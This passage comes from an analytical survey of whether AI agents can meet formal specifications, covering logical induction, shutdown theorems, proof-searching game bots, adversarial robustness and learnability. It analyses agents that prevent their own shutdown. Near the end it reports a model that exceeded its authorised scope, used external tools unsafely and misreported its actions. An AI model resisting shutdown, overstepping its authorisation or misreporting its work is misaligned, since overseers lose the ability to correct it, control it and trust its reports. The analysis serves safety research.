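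However, some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can compute them by trial and error. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses one to construct a class of policies for players who learn about one another. Each player assigns some probability to the policies that the others actually follow, and the players eventually come close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The paper also shows that some reflective oracles are not limit-computable, because any probability measure can be computed with the help of some reflective oracle.

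Because of this result, the paper calls real-world reflective oracles "at least distantly plausible". But a player in Matching Pennies has to show a coin at a definite time, and the player cannot tell from the program whether its current guess is final. The paper also acknowledges that it is hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, and each has a reflective oracle that produces it. If the drivers use different oracles, they may crash, even though each oracle satisfies every condition.

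### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the requirements on probabilities enough that an algorithm can meet them. The probabilities need not be coherent at any particular time. Each day, a program lists another batch of theorems of a theory such as Peano arithmetic, and the algorithm revises its probabilities.

The logical induction criterion treats these probabilities as market prices. If φ has probability 0.4, a trader can buy or sell a share in φ for 0.4, and the share is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. A trader is a polynomial-time program that chooses its trades based on the prices, and the amounts it trades must vary continuously with those prices. The criterion requires that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This covers profits and losses under every assignment of truth values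 that the theorems listed so far leave open.

If a simple pattern generates an endless series of theorems whose prices stay below 0.9, a trader could buy a share in one, wait until that theorem appears on the list, and then buy another. Each purchase would earn at least 0.1, so the trader's profits would have no limit. An algorithm that meets the criterion must therefore learn to price such theorems near 1, often long before their proofs appear. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that such an algorithm learns to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own current probabilities.

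Their algorithm works as follows:

1. List all possible traders, and add more of them to the market each day.
2. Stop each trader from making any trade that could take its losses beyond a fixed budget.
3. Combine the traders into a single fund, with smaller weights for those further down the list so that the total stays finite.
4. Each day, find prices at which the fund can make almost no profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

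Suitable prices exist for the last step even though the fund's trades depend on them. Suppose there is only one sentence. If the fund would sell at a price of 0, then 0 is suitable, because the fund gives away shares and receives nothing. If it would buy at a price of 1, then 1 is suitable, because it pays 1 for shares worth at most 1. Otherwise, as the price rises from 0 to 1, the amount it would buy changes continuously from positive to negative, so at some price it does not trade. With several sentences, the same argument needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous function from a cube to itself maps some point to itself.

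Here the program needs only an approximate fixed point. It can try finer and finer combinations of rational prices until the fund could gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ on day n, which limits the fund's total gains to 1. If some trader could make unlimited profits, the fund could too, so no trader can.

Although the algorithm is computable, it is far too slow for practical use. Each day it simulates more traders, searches combinations of prices, and considers up to 2ᵐ ways of making m sentences true or false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices converge to a coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to everything the theory proves, but no program can compute such an assignment with an error of less than 1/4. So even on a faster computer, no program can calculate, for every sentence, a day by which its price will be that close to its final value.

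Early prices can also be arbitrarily bad. Setting every price on the first million days to 0 gives traders only a limited extra profit, so the algorithm still meets the criterion. Logical induction resembles S2 in that no finite record of its prices can show that it fails. An engineer who needs good probabilities by a certain date has to require this separately.

### Requirements for shutdown

Soares and colleagues posed a different kind of specification in 2015. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that they wanted agents that tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, do not manipulate or deceive their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct them as the agents change. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley studied a narrower list of requirements: the agent should shut down when someone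 presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

Thornley considers a state in which the agent can influence the button. Suppose that if the agent leaves the button alone, someone will press it with probability 0.5. The action Prevent reduces this probability to 0.1, and the action Press raises it to 0.9. Let U be the lottery over outcomes that the agent predicts if nobody presses the button, and D the lottery that it predicts if somebody does. He assumes the following about the agent's preferences and choices:

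1. Menu-independence: whether the agent prefers one option to another does not depend on which other options are available.
2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Monotonicity: if the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.
4. Indifference to shifts between equals: moving probability from one lottery to another that the agent ranks equally does not change how good the whole is.
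5. Backward induction: the agent predicts its own later choices and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
6. Indifference to attempted manipulation: the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the button.

Under the theorem, an agent that prefers U to D will reliably choose Prevent, and one that prefers D to U will reliably choose Press.

The agent can work out U and D in advance, by the fifth assumption. The sixth makes it indifferent to how it reached a given outcome, and the fourth lets us replace the lotteries that follow each action with U and D. Prevent then amounts to a 0.9 chance of U, Leave to a 0.5 chance and Press to a 0.1 chance. If the agent prefers U to D, monotonicity implies that it prefers Prevent to Leave and Leave to Press. Transitivity and menu-independence ensure that this ranking holds when all three actions are available.

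A competent agent can usually achieve more if it keeps running, so it will usually prefer U. The requirements then contradict the six assumptions, so at least one requirement or assumption must be dropped. This inconsistency proof does not show that every agent resists shutdown.

Thorstad adds an earlier step at which a human may ask the agent to shut down, and he rejects the sixth assumption for agents that have received such a request. An agent that cares about human preferences is not indifferent between two histories in which it received a request, one where it pressed the button and one where it prevented the pressing. The six assumptions therefore do not describe it.

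A simple construction supports the claim that the sixth assumption is essential. Suppose an agent prefers the action with the lowest probability that it has manipulated the button, and breaks ties by how well the actions serve its goals. This agent chooses Leave in Thornley's example and can satisfy the other five assumptions. Hilbert used the same method to show that one axiom does not follow from others.

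Thornley objects that it would be hard to train agents to be averse to manipulating the button. Thorstad replies that agents need special training for this only if they would otherwise cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. The two disagree about which agents people can make, and the theorem does not settle that question.

Thorstad also describes a response that keeps the sixth assumption. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be disastrous, so an agent that takes this evidence into account may prefer D to U. But Thornley's theorem then implies that the agent will choose Press, which violates Thornley's requirement that it not cause the button to be pressed. Thorstad can accept this because his version of the specification omits that requirement, so his response does not show that Thornley's original list is satisfiable.

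### Constructions that avoid the shutdown theorem

The theorem applies only if the agent prefers U to D or D to U. Making it indifferent between them does not work in general. Let U⁺ be a slightly better version of U. If the agent were indifferent between D and each of them, transitivity would make it indifferent between U and U⁺, even though U⁺ is better. An agent with incomplete preferences, however, can have no preference between D and either U or U⁺ without ranking D as equal to either.

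Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026) that uses this idea. Their agents should have preferences only between histories of the same length. Since shutting down makes a history shorter, such an agent has no preference between U and D, and the theorem does not apply. Where it can influence the length, the agent should choose among the available lengths at random. Cullen and colleagues measure this with the formula

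Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability of a history of length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality is highest when each has probability 1/2. They also measure usefulness by comparing the agent's result at each length with the best possible result at that length. Their agents scored nearly as high as possible on both measures in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to postpone the end of the game.

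Thorstad objects that this sacrifices competence. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or 100 in a long one. A neutral agent plays each game half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, whereas an agent that always postpones the end collects 100. Both have a usefulness of 1, because each collects as many coins as possible for the length of game it plays. Thornley's list does not specify whether competence is measured by average coins or by usefulness, so it is unclear whether the neutral agent satisfies the list.

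*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over other tasks. It argues that if the value of shutting down is simply added to the value of the task, a robot can be both useful and shutdownable only if the value of shutting down depends on the instruction. Even then, if obedience were worth 10 units, a task worth 11 would justify disobeying. The paper therefore ranks outcomes lexicographically, comparing obedience first and considering the task only when obedience is equal.

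Giving obedience strict priority over the task satisfies the requirement if the robot knows whether each action would count as obeying. If the robot is uncertain, this priority can determine every decision. When one plan carries a one-in-a-billion risk of disobedience and another a two-in-a-billion risk, the robot must choose the first, even if that plan fails at the task. Two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the task would rarely affect the choice. To make the robot useful, an engineer would have to treat slightly different risks as equal, which weakens the guarantee.

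### Agents that search for proofs

In open-source game theory, each player is a program that can read the other's source code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies such programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other player loses 1. The program DupocBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

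DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. Because the proof system is sound, DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. Against a program that always defects, no such proof exists, so DupocBot defects at every budget k.

Duclaux and colleagues use the completeness theorem to analyse how DupocBot(k) plays against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Their programs search for proofs in Peano arithmetic with an extra axiom about the numbers that stand for the two actions. The sentence "for every k, CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(k)" is true in every model of this theory, so it has a proof of some fixed length. Applying this proof to a particular k adds a few steps that write out k, and the length of these steps grows only with the logarithm of k. For every sufficiently large k, the full proof therefore fits within k symbols, and both programs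 cooperate.

The completeness theorem does not give the value of N. If the shortest proof were a million symbols long, DupocBot(1000) would defect against a program that always cooperates, even though the proof and the completeness theorem would both be correct. For this sentence, or any other known to be provable, a program can search until it finds a proof and then count the symbols. But no program can compute, for every sentence, provable or not, a length within which it has a proof if it has one at all. Such a program would let us decide whether any given sentence is provable, which Church and Turing showed is impossible.

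When DupocBot(k) faces a copy of itself, the sentence it tries to prove is true only if its own search succeeds, so completeness is not enough. Duclaux and colleagues instead use a bounded form of Löb's theorem, a result about sentences that would be true if they were provable. Let φ(k) state that DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself. The theory proves that if φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ(k) is true, since DupocBot would find the proof and cooperate. The theorem then implies that φ(k) has such a proof, and so the two copies cooperate, whenever the budget k is above some threshold, which is again unspecified. Duclaux and colleagues checked these arguments in the proof assistant Lean.

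### What a possible agent needs besides a consistent specification

These proofs establish the existence of quite different things, and only some of them could be part of an agent.

| Requirements | Method of proof | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Self-describing probabilities | Kakutani's fixed-point theorem | An assignment that no program can compute |
| Reflective oracle | Fixed point | An oracle, which a program can compute by trial and error if it is suitably chosen |
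| Logical induction criterion | Explicit algorithm | A program whose prices become accurate after an unpredictable delay |
| Thornley's shutdown list, his six assumptions and a preference between U and D | Derivation of a contradiction | No agent |
| DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot | Completeness theorem | A proof of unspecified length |

To describe a possible agent, a list of requirements must specify what the agent can compute before it must act. Adding this limit can make a satisfiable list unsatisfiable. For example, suppose we require that whenever an agent searches for a proof of up to k symbols and fails, there is a proof that the search failed. The theory that DupocBot uses meets this requirement if the proof of failure can be any length, because checking all derivations of up to k symbols is a finite calculation. But the requirement can become unsatisfiable if the proof of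 failure must also fit within k symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues refute this with a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the theory would have proved something false. The search therefore fails and the program defects. This failure cannot be proved within k symbols by proving that the program defects, because the search would have found that proof.

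For some agents, nobody knows whether the budget is enough. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is a particular program and cooperates if it finds none. DupocBot is not that program, so CupodTrollBot cooperates with it. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot could do this for all large k, the theory would have a proof, about n symbols long, that no derivation of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Such proofs must be longer than some fixed positive power of n, but whether about n symbols are enough is an open problem. Both programs are fully specified and always halt, yet whether DupocBot cooperates at large budgets depends on the length of a theory's proofs of a limited form of its own consistency.

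## Whether training can find a system that satisfies the specification

To make a learned agent, engineers choose a neural network with adjustable numbers, called weights, and an algorithm changes the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples. To conclude that this process will produce a system that satisfies a specification, one needs four claims:

1. Some function satisfies the specification.
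2. A network of the chosen size and layout computes that function, or comes close enough to it.
3. Some algorithm can find suitable weights from the available data.
4. The algorithm needs only a feasible amount of data and time.

Each claim can fail even if all the earlier ones hold.

### What universal approximation guarantees

The universal approximation theorem is the usual reason for believing that a suitable network exists. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and applies a fixed activation function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) states the theorem for continuous activation functions. Networks can approximate every continuous function of d real numbers, to any accuracy on any closed and bounded region,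 if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial.

So if a continuous function satisfies a specification with some margin for error, a network does too. The theorem does not directly cover a strategy whose output depends on an ever longer history, because the number of inputs, d, is fixed. It also does not cover a classifier that jumps from 0 to 1, unless there is a gap between the two classes in which a continuous function can rise. Most importantly, it puts no limit on the size of the network, so the network an engineer has chosen may be too small.

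The size a network needs can depend heavily on its architecture. *Rosenblatt's First Theorem and Frugality of Deep Learning* compares two networks for a maze puzzle in which n paths run through L stages. A shallow network can solve it with about (n!)ᴸ neurons, while a deep one needs about 2Ln². For five paths and three stages, that is about 1,728,000 neurons for the shallow network and 150 for the deep one.

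The theorem also gives no method for finding the weights. *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* studies a function with a known exact deep solution that is exponentially smaller than the shallow one. In simulations, training was much harder with this small network. It worked better when the network had a few more neurons than the solution needs, mainly in the first hidden layer. The extra neurons were unnecessary when the first layer's connections matched the structure of the problem.

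### Accurate networks that are unstable

Trained image classifiers are often accurate but unstable, so altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can change its label. Bastounis and colleagues construct problems in which training produces an accurate but unstable network even though a stable and accurate one exists.

Their functions label each point of a square, or of a higher-dimensional cube, as 0 or 1. In one case, the label depends only on the first coordinate, x₁. The label is 1 if 1/x₁, rounded up to a whole number, is odd, and 0 if it is even. The labels form stripes that get narrower towards x₁ = 0, with boundaries at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The examples lie inside the stripes, and their second coordinate, x₂, is 0 if the label is 0 and a small positive number δ if the label is 1.

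| Stripe | x₁ | x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.400 | δ | 1 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.222 | δ | 1 |

A tiny network can classify every example correctly by ignoring x₁ and computing x₂/δ. But changing x₂ from δ to 0 changes its output from 1 to 0, while the correct label is still 1. The construction works however small δ is.

Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) describe the same problem with a thought experiment in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* A person in a foreign country hears a word whenever a picture shows a fire truck, and each of those pictures also has a small blue line in the corner. Given these pictures, the word could mean "fire truck", "blue line" or just "line". Thesing and colleagues conjecture that deep learning usually finds a "false structure" like the blue line because it is simpler to learn.

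A network that relies on x₁ avoids this weakness but has to be larger. Along a line, the graph of a ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces. One hidden layer of N neurons gives at most N + 1 pieces, and each further layer can split every piece again, so hidden layers of N₁, N₂, … neurons give at most M = (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)… pieces. For example, two layers of ten neurons each give at most 121. Within a piece, the output cannot rise and then fall, so it cannot match the labels 0, 1, 0. If x₂ is 0 everywhere, the network therefore misclassifies at least one of any three neighbouring examples that lie on the same piece.

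Bastounis and colleagues choose the probabilities of the stripes so that larger samples keep reaching narrower ones. Suppose there are r training examples and s validation examples, with

r + s ≥ C · max(p⁻³, (qM)^(3/2)),

where C is a constant. For any distance ε fixed in advance, they construct a source of examples for which all of the following hold with probability greater than 1 − p:

- Some network of the chosen size classifies all the training and validation examples correctly.
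- Every network of the chosen size makes mistakes within a distance ε of at least q examples. A single change to at most two coordinates produces all q mistakes.
- A network with other dimensions classifies every point correctly within a certain smaller distance of the examples.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that stable and accurate networks exist but that deep learning does not find them. More data does not help, and neither does adversarial training, in which the algorithm trains on deliberately perturbed examples.

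The statement about mistakes covers every network of the chosen size, trained or not. Training fails to find a stable network in this case because none of that size exists. The problem is therefore what networks of that size can represent, and the engineer has to choose a larger one. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the size must change with the data, and they count choosing it beforehand as part of the standard method. But engineers are free to use larger networks for larger data sets.

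The number of examples the theorem requires also limits what it implies about existing systems. The proof takes C to be at least 64, so the theorem requires at least two million examples for a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, even with q = 1. It requires more than 60 billion for two such layers, and each further layer multiplies the requirement by more than 30,000.

The stability guarantee for the other network is also very weak. It extends only to a distance of (Cn)⁻⁴ from each example, where n is the larger of r and s divided by p. With a million training examples, at most a million validation examples, and p = 0.1, the distance is less than 10⁻³⁵. Changing one pixel of an ordinary image by one level out of 255 is a far larger perturbation. The theorem therefore does not show that its problems have a solution that is robust in practice.

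### Data that an algorithm can read only approximately

Training usually aims for a network whose cost, a measure of its errors on the training examples, is close to the lowest possible for its size. Such a network always exists, but a second theorem by Bastounis and colleagues shows that, for some classification functions, no randomised algorithm can compute such a network's outputs on its own training examples with probability above 1/2 for every training set. The theorem applies to every network size, provided there are at least 3M training examples.

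It assumes that the algorithm cannot read the data exactly. The algorithm may ask for every coordinate to within 2⁻ᵏ, for any k it likes, but it has to stop asking at some point. The striped examples show why this matters. Consider two training sets:

- In set A, x₂ is 0 in every example, so no network of the chosen size fits all the labels. Each one is wrong by at least 1/2 on some example.
- In set B, x₂ is δ in the even-numbered stripes, so a network of the chosen size fits all the labels.

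Suppose an algorithm works on set A and stops after reading the coordinates to within 2⁻ᵏ. If δ is less than 2⁻ᵏ, it could have received the same readings from set B and would then have given the same output. That output cannot be close to the right answer for both sets. A randomised algorithm can guess, but if it guesses one set more often, it fails on the other more than half the time.

Bastounis and colleagues show that an algorithm would fail even if it could look up a near-optimal network for any rounded version of the data, so the difficulty does not come from training getting stuck at a poor solution.

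One objection is that data sets consist of numbers with finitely many digits, which a program can read exactly. If the data are exact and the cost is the mean squared error, finding a near-optimal ReLU network becomes a problem about polynomial inequalities, which Tarski's algorithm for the real numbers can solve, though far too slowly to be useful. Bastounis and colleagues reply that most software uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers such as 1/3, and that this rounding often has the same effect as a small error in the data.

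A more important objection for someone who starts from a specification is that the theorem is about the network with the lowest cost, which still gets some labels wrong on set A. If the engineer knows that some network of the chosen size fits all the examples, a simple search will find one that fits as closely as required. The search tries networks with rational weights one after another, reading the data more and more precisely, until it can verify that one fits that closely. The theorem rules out a single algorithm that also works when no network fits, but it does not give an example of a network that satisfies a specification on the training data and that no algorithm can find.

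*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) contains a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. No algorithm can approximate the loss-minimising weights for every data set, but this does not rule out an algorithm that approximates the function the network computes. An engineer usually needs only the function, which very different weights can produce.

### How many digits an algorithm can compute

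A buyer needs one tonne of steel and can get it from two suppliers with almost the same price. The best plan is to buy it all from the cheaper one, or to split it in any way if the prices are equal. An algorithm that can read the prices only approximately may have to stop before it can determine which is lower. It might then recommend buying half a tonne from each supplier. But slightly unequal prices can give the same readings, and for those prices the recommended plan is half a tonne away from the best one, although it costs the buyer almost nothing extra.

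In *The Extended Smale's 9th Problem* (2021), Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić study this effect in linear programming, which generalises the buyer's problem, and in related methods from statistics. For every whole number K greater than 2, there are classes of problems for which:

- no algorithm can compute K correct digits of the solution for every problem in the class, even a randomised one that needs to succeed only with a probability above 1/2;
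- some algorithm can compute K − 1 correct digits, but there is no limit on how long it may take;
- an algorithm can compute K − 2 correct digits in polynomial time.

In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021) proved a result of the same form for neural networks that solve problems from scientific computing, such as reconstructing an image from a scanner's measurements. In some cases a highly accurate network exists, yet no training algorithm can compute one that is correct to K digits with probability above 1/2. An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits only if it can use arbitrarily many training examples, but it can reach K − 2 digits with a fixed number.

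*Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI* (2022), by the same three researchers, states the result more starkly, saying that in some cases no algorithm can train a stable and accurate system, even though such a system exists. The theorem about digits is milder. It says that no training algorithm can be relied on to meet a specification that requires K digits, but one can if the specification requires only K − 2. A requirement on a learned system should therefore state how much error it allows.

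The achievable accuracy is often good enough. For one method of recovering signals from noisy measurements, Bastounis and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, the limit on accuracy lies between half the noise level and a small multiple of it, so more digits would mostly describe the noise. They also point out that the computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, relied on linear programs from a class that no algorithm can solve in general. However, they found that standard software fails even on simple problems drawn at random from common distributions, not only on contrived ones.

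Medical imaging researchers responded similarly. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) accepts the theoretical results but concludes that networks for image reconstruction "can and cannot be computed under different conditions". Researchers then have to find out which conditions a particular scanner meets.

### Image classes that are far enough apart

The stripes become so narrow that no classifier can be robust to perturbations of a useful size. Ordinary photographs may be easier to classify robustly. Suppose a specification requires a classifier to label every image correctly, even if someone changes each pixel value by up to ε. No classifier can satisfy it if two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, because some image in between would need both labels. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured whether this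 happens in four standard data sets. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is the largest difference at any pixel.

| Data set | Usual ε | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
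| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances are greater than 2ε. In CIFAR-10, for example, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 of the 255 levels at some pixel, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 levels. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

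Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues then prove that separation is sufficient. Suppose that images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and give each image the label of the nearest class. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays correct. This rule compares distances to the classes, which change gradually, so a network can approximate them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues also construct networks that are both accurate and robust on some of these data sets, as a proof of concept.

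The rule requires knowing every possible image of each class, but training provides only a sample. A new picture of a cat may be far from every dog in the training set but even farther from every cat. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not show that unseen images are separated. A referee for the 2020 NeurIPS conference called the theoretical results "fairly restrictive" because they assume perfectly separable classes. The results still count against an earlier argument that accuracy and robustness conflict, because that argument's example used overlapping classes, which lack the separation measured in real images.

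Trained networks fall well short of what separation permits. By 2024, the best networks for CIFAR-10 still mislabelled about a quarter of the test images under standard attacks with ε = 8/255. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that networks trained with the three most robust methods they tried did much better on training images than on test images, with and without attacks. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gap for two of the methods. The networks were therefore large enough to fit the training images robustly, but the methods did not generalise well from them.

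### A robust classifier that is too hard to find

Sometimes computing time is the only obstacle to finding a system that satisfies the specification. Suppose each example is a label bit followed by the same label encrypted with a secret 256-bit key. The encryption includes random padding, so two encryptions of the same label look unrelated. An error-correcting code protects the encrypted part, so an attacker who can change only a few bits cannot destroy it. The attacker can still overwrite the label bit.

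Training can easily find a classifier that copies the first bit and is always right when nobody tampers with the input. A robust classifier also exists, which ignores the first bit, corrects any errors in the rest and decrypts the label with the key. A circuit of moderate size can do this, and a network can imitate that circuit. A wrong key would typically get about half the labels wrong, so a few hundred examples are almost certainly enough to identify the right one. Given unlimited time, an algorithm could find it by trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys.

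But no feasible algorithm can learn a robust classifier if the encryption is secure. Such a classifier would have to work whatever the first bit was, so anyone could use it to decrypt new labels without the key.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved in 2018 that this combination does not depend on encryption. In the classification task they constructed, relatively few examples determine a robust classifier, and a simple method finds an accurate but non-robust one. No efficient algorithm that learns only from statistical averages of the data can find a robust one. No one knows whether photographs contain anything similar, but the example with the key shows that proving a robust classifier exists, even with enough data to identify it, does not establish how long finding it will take.

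### Learning never to fail

A classifier's specification applies to one input at a time, but a requirement such as S1, that the machine never works while the button is down, applies to the machine's whole future. Data can be insufficient for such requirements in a more basic way than for a classifier's.

Suppose an agent must choose one of two actions and repeat it forever, and the specification is that it never fails. The first action never fails, and the second fails with probability 0.001 at each step. If the agent tries the second action 1,000 times before choosing, the probability that it sees no failure, and so can't tell the two actions apart, is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. But if it then repeats the second action forever, it will fail with probability 1, because the probability of no failure in n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which tends to 0.

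More trials help detect this failure rate, but for any number of trials, there is a rate small enough to escape notice. An action that fails once in 100 million steps has a 0.99 probability of showing no failure in a million trials, and it too is certain to fail eventually. Raising the failure rate from zero to any positive value, however small, reduces the probability of satisfying the specification from 1 to 0.

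Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) formalize and prove this observation in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment and observing what happens. The environments in the paper have finitely many states, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities that the agent does not know. In synthesis, by contrast, the engineer knows how the environment can behave. The rule "run the machine exactly when the button is up" is easy to write down only for someone who knows that the machine obeys its controller.

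An LTL formula is learnable in their sense if some algorithm can, in every environment and with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples the algorithm needs must grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but its computing time is not limited.

Their proof uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g and must reach a state h, which the formula F h expresses. In the first environment, action a₁ leads to h with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in g, while a₂ leads to a trap with probability p. In the second environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped. If the environment is known, the agent can reach h with probability 1 by repeating the right action.

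In N samples, the probability that the agent never leaves g is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. If it never leaves, it has learned nothing about which environment it is in, and whatever it then does, it fails with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two. For the total probability of failure to be at most δ, we need ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05 and p = 0.001, the agent needs at least 2,302 samples. With p = 10⁻⁶, it needs about 2.3 million. Since p can be as small as we like, no number of samples is enough for every environment.

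The same argument works for every formula that no fixed number of steps can decide. For each such formula, some behaviour satisfies it if repeated for ever, but after any number of repetitions a different continuation would violate it, or the reverse. For example, S2 requires the machine to work infinitely often. A machine that works at every step satisfies S2, but one that works for any number of steps and then stops for good violates it. Yang, Littman and Carbin build the two environments from these behaviours, so that learning to satisfy the formula is as hard as learning to reach h. They conclude that an LTL formula is learnable exactly if there is a number H such that the first H steps always decide whether it is true, which is not the case for S1 or S2.

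Learning can still succeed in any particular environment. Yang, Littman and Carbin tested several published algorithms with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. For each value, the probability of finding a near-optimal policy rose towards 1 with more samples, but smaller values required many more. An engineer who does not know p cannot tell how far the learning has progressed. Computing a relation by trial and error has the same drawback.

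### Weaker requirements that an agent can learn

Engineers can avoid the theorem by changing the specification, the guarantee or the range of environments. They can, for example, set a finite horizon by requiring only that the agent does not fail within 1,000 steps, though the specification then doesn't cover anything after that. A small failure rate now matters little, since an action that fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per step gets through 1,000 steps with probability 0.99. About 300,000 trials without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁵. Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that every requirement with a finite horizon is learnable. Such requirements are awkward to write in LTL, where "a holds for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 parts, but other languages express them briefly.

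Discounting gives later failures less weight without setting a deadline. One can picture it as a run that ends at random, continuing after each step with probability γ. An action that fails with probability p then fails before the end of the run with probability

p / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

For γ = 0.99, this is about 0.09 if p is 0.001 and about 0.0001 if p is 10⁻⁶. The result changes gradually with p, so an agent can estimate it from samples. Yang, Littman and Carbin conjecture that several relaxed versions of LTL, which behave like discounting, are learnable for the same reason. As γ approaches 1, the best policies approach those for the original formula, but they also become harder to learn. At any fixed γ, an agent may prefer an action that fails once in a million steps to a slightly less useful one that is safe, even though the first is certain to fail eventually if the agent keeps repeating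 it.

Another option is to keep the specification and accept whatever guarantee the data support. Yang, Littman and Carbin describe an algorithm that works within a time budget and returns a policy with a bound on how far it may be from the best one, although the bound may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

The original specification becomes learnable if the engineer knows a lower bound on the probabilities in the environment. If every possible failure has a probability of at least 0.001 per step, then 4,603 trials without a failure rule out an unsafe action with 99 per cent confidence, and an action that passes can be repeated indefinitely. The design of the environment may provide such a bound, as in a game with dice or a protocol that chooses among a few random delays. There is usually no such design for wear in a motor or the behaviour of people. Trials cannot provide the bound either,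 because a failure too rare to occur in any of them leaves no data for estimating its probability.

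## Whether a particular trained agent satisfies the specification

A proof of realizability shows that there is a strategy f such that every run of f is correct. The proof is not about any particular agent, so an engineer who has trained one still has to show that every run of that agent is correct.

The requirement that an agent act only within its authorisation is consistent and realizable, since an agent that never acts satisfies it in every environment. Yet in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably meet this requirement in internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it relied on external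 tools when this was unsafe.

S2 excluded a machine that never runs, and an agent that never acts is similarly useless to OpenAI. OpenAI also wants its agents to finish their tasks, and calls the failure to do so "model laziness". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model had become better at finishing tasks but worse at staying within its scope, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the right balance is difficult to find. The two requirements need not contradict each other. An agent could finish whatever it can do within its scope and ask the user about the rest, but training did not produce such an agent here.

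The tests settled the question because the model failed them. "Never acts outside its scope" is a claim about every run, so one run outside the scope refutes it, but no number of clean runs can prove it. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, so good results for one version do not carry over to the next. The model also did not always report its actions accurately, so engineers cannot rely on an agent's own account of whether it complied.

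### Proving a property of a trained network

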